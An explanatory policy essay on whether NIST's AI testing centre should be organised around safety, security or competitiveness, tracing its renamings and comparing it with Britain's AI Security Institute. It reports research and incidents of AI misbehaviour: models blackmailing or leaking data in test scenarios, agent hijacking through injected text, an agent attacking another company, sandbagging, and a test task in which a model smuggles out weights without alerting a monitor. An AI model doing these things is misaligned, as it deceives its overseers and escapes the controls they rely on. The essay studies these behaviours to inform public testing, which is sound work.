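# Safety, security or competitiveness as the purpose of NIST's AI measurement and standards work

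## NIST's AI programme and the names it has carried

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) includes testing AI systems, writing guidance on how to test them and helping industry agree on technical standards. Since November 2023 NIST has had a centre for testing the most advanced commercial models. The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. A bill in the House of Representatives would change the name again to emphasise security. The name changes reflect disagreement about the purpose of measuring AI among people who agree that the government should do it.

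### What kind of agency NIST is

Most of what NIST does has little to do with AI. The menu on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency had retitled by 30 September 2026, links to services such as instrument calibration, official time, and weights and measures. A grocer's scale is accurate because someone has checked it against a reference weight, and that weight against a better one, in a chain that ends at NIST. State and local officials inspect the grocer, not NIST.

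NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or stop a release. Companies let the centre test their models under voluntary agreements.

Two parts of NIST share most of the outward-facing AI work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is by far the older of the two and has worked on computing standards for decades. It maintains the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, which NIST published in January 2023. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed changing how people measure "trustworthiness" as the first of ITL's aims. The agency uses that term to cover several desired properties of an AI system, including safety and security. One ITL programme, GenAI, supports evaluations of systems that produce text, images, video and code. Another, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), helps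 organisations judge the good and bad effects of deploying a system.

The same slides list quite different focus areas for the centre, including the spread of AI through the American economy, strategic competition with China and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Its staff spend much of their time testing particular models. Developers give them access before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that they can see what the underlying model can do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

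The two units' work overlaps. The centre also writes general guidance on testing, and ITL's researchers also work on generative AI. Both units draw on a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations, including nonprofits, state governments, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

### Evaluations, standards and two kinds of protection

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. NIST uses the term "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) for the whole activity of checking a system. When it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment, the agency noted that the right method depends heavily on the use.

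A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Running one is one way to evaluate a model. Another is to have an expert spend a week trying to get past the model's safeguards, with no fixed tasks and perhaps no score. The centre's draft guidance of early 2026, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers only automated benchmarks. NIST described consistent practice even in this area as just beginning to emerge.

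A voluntary standard is an agreed technical specification that nobody is legally required to follow unless a law or contract adopts it. Companies can still have commercial reasons to follow one. For example, a printer built for a private paper format would sell poorly. In the United States, private bodies lead the writing of such standards, and NIST took this approach as the starting point for a 2026 report on how to tell whether AI standards achieve their goals. The agency contributes research and, lately, "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with outside advice and submits to the standards bodies. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that buyers may write voluntary standards into contracts, and that such standards can come to shape what counts as reasonable care.

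Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause, including accidents and a system's own misbehaviour. Security is protection against deliberate attack or misuse. Brakes that fail on a wet road are a safety problem, while a copied car key is a security problem. In-Q-Tel (2026), a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, similarly divided AI incidents into unintentional and intentional ones. The unintentional ones included user error, discrimination and data drift, in which the world changes until a system's training no longer fits it. The intentional ones included backdoors and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. The distinction is useful, but the categories can overlap, since a person who cuts a brake cable creates both a safety problem and a security problem.

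"Security" in the ordinary sense covers flaws such as a chatbot leaking its users' passwords. In Washington the word also means protecting the state from its adversaries, so a chatbot that could help a hostile government attack a power grid raises a question of national security, even if nobody has tampered with it. The centre's mission text uses the word in both senses.

### How a stated purpose becomes a test

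A framing is the stated purpose that determines which questions a measurement programme addresses first. It reaches the people who run the tests in stages. A president signs an order or Congress passes a statute, and officials turn that instruction into a mission statement. Congress also votes the money, which limits how many people the agency can hire. Those people choose the tests, and someone then decides what to publish.

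Two presidents have given NIST very different instructions on AI. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, assigned work to NIST in several sections. NIST responded in part by asking the public for advice on auditing, evaluating and red-teaming AI systems (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail). The think tank IAPS urged in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers get enough access, independence and resources to do the job properly. By January 2025 the Safety Institute had published a second draft of guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models.

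Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and called for an action plan. The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. It recommended more than 90 actions, over 25 of which name NIST directly. One of them was to test leading Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and censorship. That autumn the centre published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they repeat party narratives. In its slides, NIST linked this finding to that recommendation.

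The plan also called for NIST to lead the work of including AI in the standards and procedures for responding to technical incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented that passage to a workshop in May 2026 as the starting point for future guidance. Raunak works at ITL and Cihon at the centre.

The sequence is not always so orderly. The centre's June 2025 mission text already included assessments of "adversary AI systems", seven weeks before the plan came out. An order also does not itself provide funding. The Safety Institute started with about $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and the White House has since proposed cuts to NIST as a whole. Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* suggested in May 2025 that NIST's resources would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than a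 new name.

### The names in order

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit and two days after Biden signed his order. The Commerce Department assigned it to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, primarily by evaluating the most advanced models. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. That month NIST also launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members.

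The institute continued after the order it had served was revoked. In February 2025 Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in the spring the American institute narrowly avoided large staff cuts. In May two people familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which listed largely the same duties the institute already had. A name that included "safety" was therefore still in circulation within weeks of the final decision, which is some evidence that the eventual change had not been settled in January.

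On 3 June 2025 the Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* introduced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would stay inside NIST and work with ITL. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". He was thus objecting to how he thought others had used national security, while keeping it as a reason for testing. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that the centre's primary role had stayed more or less the same.

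The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. Its scope now includes innovation and adoption as well as measurement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the January 2025 order and the action plan among the policies that NIST cited for the change.

The latest name, "Super Intelligence", comes from Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump signed it a week after arguing in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated reason is that today's systems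 far exceed what people had in mind when the older term came into use. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reproduces the order in full, describes the change as an effort to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

For the moment, the order uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence as already defined in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A bank's fraud filter would seem to qualify. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a still theoretical machine that surpasses people in every domain.

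That may change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him proposed legislation with a new federal definition. No proposal appears to have become public by 5 December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order leaves open whether anyone outside the government will see the proposal, as Arnold & Porter noted. Only Congress can change the statute, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

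By 24 November, NIST had put the centre's new title online, on a page headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation". The mission text beneath the title is close to the June 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Agencies do not have to rewrite old documents, so several sets of terms are now in use at once. One list of NIST news items includes two from the same centre under different names, a CAISI evaluation of a DeepSeek model from the spring and a CAISSI draft on "SI-driven uplift", meaning the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

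### Five views of the purpose

Some people want NIST to organise the work around safety, so that the centre first checks whether a model could do serious harm through accident, misuse or its own misbehaviour. Those who put security first want it to concentrate on attackers, weapons and hostile states. Advocates of trustworthiness want NIST to begin with harms to members of the public, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Those who favour competitiveness think the tests and standards should help American companies build and sell AI, and help everyone else adopt it, ahead of China. There is also a case for measurement science alone, with no policy goal in the name, where NIST would make the tests valid and repeatable regardless of who uses the results.

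## The case for organising the work around safety

On 21 May 2024, as governments met in Seoul to discuss AI, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the AI Safety Institute, then about six months old. The vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed problems that mostly concerned measurement: a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models, immature methods of testing and validation, and little national or international coordination. The institute aimed to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good practice, and support others working on the same problems.

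The appeal to science explains why the job went to a measurement agency. The political argument depends on the claim about benefits. Raimondo did not regard safety tests as a cost to industry, saying in the Commerce Department's release that "safety fosters innovation." If she was right, money spent on the tests also helps American companies sell AI.

Britain's AI institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), defended the word in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*: "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe." Lutnick renamed the American institute that June. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took the change as a sign of a deeper shift in national priorities, from a vision of AI governance that emphasised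 long-term risk and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

The day after the renaming, Carvão had written in his newsletter that security deals with technical and operational matters, while safety can extend to the ways people and institutions use AI. He thought that wider scope would be lost. He liked the centre's new emphasis on standards and wanted Congress to fund the centre permanently, but he wondered whether security would be enough.

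By 2026, people with these concerns talked less about the name than about the work. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, prioritised catastrophic risk, including AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend.

### Harms without an attacker

The argument begins with the damage AI often does when nobody is attacking it. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Brennen (2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*) presented a count of 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. The count stops before ChatGPT's release, takes no account of how bad each incident was, and probably misses attacks, since successful intruders have good reason to keep quiet. But it does show that failures without an attacker are common.

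Many such failures are ordinary unreliability, as when a medical tool misses a disease. Others involve AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. On 16 October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for what they call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The definition therefore covers an agent that wires money unprompted, but not one that does so because an attacker planted an instruction in an email. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the AI system as the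 target of a cybersecurity incident but the source of a control incident.

A programme that looks only for adversaries will tend to miss the unprompted transfer, because its testers write malicious instructions and record whether the model follows them.

The centre's current mission gives safety advocates some reason to worry, because NIST directs its national-security evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not mention accidents or loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for both, but "demonstrable" may be more restrictive, because nobody can demonstrate a failure that has not yet come to light. Researchers already favour familiar risks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, classed 170 as tests for known risks with predetermined triggers,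 and found only two that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour.

Yet the centre has done some of this work without "safety" in its name. It helped write the October practices and held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST published the findings in March 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that the centre still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The old name also didn't guarantee a focus on accidents. The Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse included appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, all of which involve a malicious person. Defenders of a safety mandate can fairly reply that work that depends on current staff's interests may end when they leave.

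The government has a reason to run these tests even though developers know their own models best. A developer that publishes a test in which its model blackmails someone bears the expense and the bad publicity, while its rivals and customers benefit from the warning without sharing either. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI with the car industry, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, share the data and set national standards. AI companies largely police themselves. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest.

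The reason for wanting a public tester is that developers who report voluntarily largely decide what outsiders learn. They do sometimes publish bad news, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it disclosed that one of its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A public tester also has to publish its findings, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

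### What this view would test first

Work organised around safety would give high priority to measuring misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what a system's developers or users intended. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave language models 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85 per cent of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1 per cent. A second, independent grader produced almost the same scores. However, the two halves of the test correlated only moderately (0.70), and behaviour in fiction may not carry over to a real office. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

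The same researchers ran InjecAgent, a test of agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, text that an AI agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. After the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, a model's resistance to hijacking was only weakly associated with avoiding blackmail and leaks (0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and they could not distinguish that figure from zero. The study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real link, so it does not prove that the two are unrelated. Still, it gives testers reason not to assume that a model that resists attackers will behave well when no one is attacking it.

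Tests for loss of human control would come next, and the October practices suggest how to run them. Operators define in advance what an agent may do and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when the agent goes outside those bounds. They also use people and AI systems to attack their own monitors and control measures before relying on them. The agencies wrote this advice for organisations that train and evaluate agents, but a government tester could use the same set-up to compare models. It could also count near-misses, which the agencies define separately as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

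Designers of safety benchmarks give less attention to reliability in critical uses. A model can do well on familiar data and badly when conditions change, a problem machine-learning researchers have studied for years as "distribution shift". Yu and colleagues placed only five of their 210 benchmarks in the category for problems like this, which are well documented but generally ignored by safety testers. A public programme could therefore add a good deal here with existing methods.

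### An elastic word

A common objection is that "safety" can mean almost anything. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed on the meaning of AI security but not of safety. For some, safety meant that a self-driving car stops at red lights. Others counted deepfakes and biased decisions as safety problems. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, said safety included keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

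Yu and colleagues used a definition that covers all of this: an "endeavor dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems". A definition that wide is useful for collecting benchmarks but gives little help to an official with $10 million a year who has to choose between a bioweapons test and a test for offensive speech.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measure different abilities, so none can stand in for the others. Averaging their scores also gives extra weight to any behaviour that several of them cover. Among the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and the second-worst on InjecAgent. Its good AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

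This is a good reason to stop publishing a single safety score but a weaker reason to abandon safety as a purpose, since a tester can report blackmail, hijacking and unreliability separately, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) recommends for distinct abilities. Advocates disagree about how narrowly to define safety. Carvão valued the word partly because it is broad enough to include unfairness and other social harms, and a narrower definition would leave less room for them.

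The breadth of the word "safety" also made it a political target. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI (quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). Sestito worried in February 2025 that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media, and Lutnick made his complaint about censorship four months later.

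A test that records whether a model blackmails an executive does not restrict anyone's speech, so the censorship charge does not apply to the core of the safety programme. But an agency that relies on annual appropriations and voluntary access to models cannot ignore how its name sounds to the party in power. Carson seems to have reasoned this way. In June 2025, four months after his remark about the British institute, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

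The concern has also spread to people who prefer a label other than safety. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House bill that would put security in the centre's name. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he cites "the loss of control at OpenAI" as evidence that the centre's mission is urgent.

### Safety scores that track capability

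A more technical objection is that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They put the models' scores on twelve general tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on the same scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

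Finally they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. The general tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.68, and the researchers regarded anything under 0.40 as low. Higher safety scores always meant safer behaviour. Some of the results were:

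| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as organ transplants | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
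| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as safety work, which the researchers called safetywashing. They cited Google DeepMind, which had reported a version of a bias test as a safety measure even though the test's designers had included that version as a question-answering comparison.

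The finding weakens claims about research progress more than it weakens the case for government testing. A hospital that wants to know whether a model repeats medical myths has little reason to care whether the model improved through safety research or greater size. But a test is a poor use of a small public tester's money if anyone could predict the result from a general capability score.

The bottom half of the table suggests where funding would achieve more. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test examine what it does, and more capable models tended to do worse on both. Ren and colleagues offered this distinction tentatively and advised testers to measure the correlation between safety scores and capability every time. The weapons result is different because that benchmark deducts points for knowledge, which makes a negative correlation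 almost inevitable.

Later work on agents fits the distinction between knowing and doing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks and notes several in which agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. It also reports preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own.

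That pattern may not hold generally. Among Wang and colleagues' original 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so more capable models tended to behave worse. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Models with similar capability scores still differed in safety from one developer to another. The comparison covered only a few models from each company and cannot explain that difference, but it shows that a buyer cannot infer a model's safety from its capability score.

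A benchmark can also fail for reasons unrelated to capability. R-Judge has a model label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and scores the answers with F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which were making real distinctions between records.

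### Narrower definitions

Ren and colleagues proposed limiting AI safety research to goals that researchers can separate empirically from general gains in capability. This would prevent most safetywashing, but it suits NIST poorly. More capable systems cause fewer random accidents, so reliability in critical uses might no longer count as safety, although it is one of the things safety advocates most want a public body to check.

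Yu and colleagues recommend an older approach from engineering, which treats risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

One of their examples shows why a pass rate can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. The researchers multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur in a collection of real conversations. They estimated that failures involving hate or toxicity would occur in roughly 7 of every 100,000 queries, about six times the rate for self-harm. The calculation leaves out severity, which a tester would have to add before deciding which problem to address first.

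The October 2026 definition of a control incident is narrower still. It covers uninstructed actions that break an operator's limits, which testers can observe without having to judge whether speech is offensive. It leaves out an agent that stays within its limits but gives a patient the wrong dose. NIST may cover such cases elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a two-part update of its main incident guidance, with Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

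## The case for organising the work around security

Cybersecurity comes first in that plan, and people who want NIST to organise its AI work around security would mostly keep it there. They start with someone who means harm, because a tester can work out what that person wants to do, attempt it and record whether the attempt succeeds. The view has supporters in both American parties and in the British government, but they do not all mean the same thing by "security".

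### Protecting the model and protecting the country

Security work may protect the AI system or the country. The experts Axios interviewed in February 2025 agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. In national security, AI itself may be the weapon. Some cases involve both kinds of security. For example, a terrorist who wants a model to explain how to make a nerve agent may first need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

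Lutnick's June 2025 mission for the centre starts with guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", then turns to AI capabilities that may threaten the nation. A later item, looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI, covers both concerns, because such a backdoor would be both a software flaw and a foreign operation.

Representative Obernolte's House bill also mixes two meanings of security. The official summary on the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* page is about "securing artificial intelligence systems". But in the bill's text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the new Center for AI Security and Innovation's first job is to measure AI risks, "including national security risks and economic security risks". Attacks on models appear later in the text, and the bill does not define economic security.

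Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed Britain's institute, used "security" mostly to mean national security, but he also included crimes such as fraud, which need not involve a foreign state or a computer break-in. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, connects national security to the security of AI models, arguing that an army that relies on a model with security holes makes its country less secure.

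### Threats that a tester can specify

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes in detail how it turns threats into tests in *Our Research Agenda*. Its cyber team works with the country's cybersecurity agency and others to pick scenarios in which AI-assisted hacking could do serious damage. The team works out which skills a model would need in each scenario and how expert its user would have to be. It then builds tasks that require those skills, up to roughly the level of a professional. The institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests when it wrote the agenda. It also had specialists work with the models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get a model to do.

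A test can still be poor when the threat is well defined. For its work on crime, the institute wrote requests such as one for advice on embezzling from a company without alerting the auditors. Its staff reworded or repeated the requests to make a large set and ran them on various models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high rate of substantial help shows that a model will often assist with such requests, but not that its answers give an embezzler more than a search engine would. The institute therefore planned studies comparing the help models give with what people can find online.

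Another argument for the security focus is that it limits the American centre's work, because the centre's mission refers to "demonstrable" risks. Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as cover for censorship. If the centre has to demonstrate a risk, an official who dislikes a chatbot's politics cannot easily present that dislike as a security problem. The limit also gives companies a fair idea of what the testers will look for, and gives a small centre grounds for turning work away. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), a spokesperson for Kyle's department similarly called the British institute's mandate "now crystal clear".

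The word "security" need not exclude loss of control, although safety advocates worry that it excludes failures nobody has seen yet. Testers can demonstrate an ability in a laboratory even if no model has used it elsewhere. The risk also became much easier to demonstrate when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its model had attacked Hugging Face.

The argument's weakness is that the limit covers only one of the centre's duties. The Department of Commerce applied the word "demonstrable" to the evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre also examines "the possibility of backdoors" and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and "malign foreign influence" could cover a good deal of speech. The House bill's limit is also loose. It would give the centre's director 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, in coordination with intelligence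 and cybersecurity officials, and "economic security" could be read very broadly.

A focus on security does have bipartisan support in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee backed Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. In February, two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced their own bill to put the centre into law, with safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. But according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, a version of the Senate bill had already cleared committee on a voice vote in 2024, when the centre still had "safety" in its name. Some of the support may therefore be for having a government tester at all, rather than for the focus on security. The agreement has also cost little so far. Obernolte proposed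 $100 million a year, five times the amount in his bill, but withdrew the amendment even though the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

Perhaps the best reason for a government to do this work is that it knows things companies do not. A developer can check whether its model explains a step in making a pathogen, but is less likely to know which steps real terrorist groups have failed at, or which weaknesses a foreign intelligence service is exploiting in the power grid. UK AISI credits its partners in defence and intelligence with giving it "deep insight into existing threats". Under its 2025 mission, the American centre leads only unclassified evaluations, though it works on methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The House bill would also allow classified tests, which would make the results harder for outsiders to check.

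Some evidence suggests that a public tester with intelligence ties finds more vulnerabilities. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff, so the comparison cannot show how much intelligence ties helped.

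### Britain's change of name

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

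The release also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out that when Britain launched the institute in November 2023, its stated aim was to explore all the risks of AI, starting with social harms. Ten days after his Munich speech, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Both accounts can be true if the institute never did much of the work on social harms that its founders had promised. In that case, the renaming dropped a stated aim more than it changed the institute's work.

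Critics thought the promise mattered. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that security and transparency support each other and that bias belongs in any account of safe AI. Kyle (2025) responded in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, saying his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. He did not say that either would test new models before release, as the AI Security Institute does.

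In the same letter, Kyle kept loss of control within the remit. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country must not ignore these risks.

The institute acted on that. Its research agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised that May, covers much more than security, although Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) claims that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". Three of the agenda's six risk areas were cyber misuse, criminal misuse and science that could help build weapons. The other three were autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and "societal resilience". The institute added the last of these in 2025, and it includes problems that can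 arise without an attacker, such as overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that damage health, and job losses.

For autonomous systems, the institute had built 50 tasks based on the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model tries to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting another model monitoring it. The planned work included tests for "sandbagging", when a model hides what it can do because it has detected the test.

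Funding followed a similar pattern. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first grant fund under the new name. The fund offered up to £200,000 for research, including work on human oversight and control of AI. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute had backed 60 alignment projects through a programme with £27 million in total funding.

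The institute now defines its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without using the word "safety" or "security". It has moved to the Cabinet Office, and it lists alignment, control and autonomy alongside cyber misuse among its research areas. A safety institute could have sent the letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November 2026, in which the institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as believing, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

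UK ministers have also stretched the meaning of "security". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that they intend to amend a cybersecurity bill to help organisations deal with "loss-of-control" risks.

Britain's experience is good evidence that a security name need not end safety work, but weaker evidence about what would happen at NIST. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. With $10 million, the American centre may have to interpret "security" more literally than UK AISI, which can afford a broader reading.

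### An objection from safety engineering

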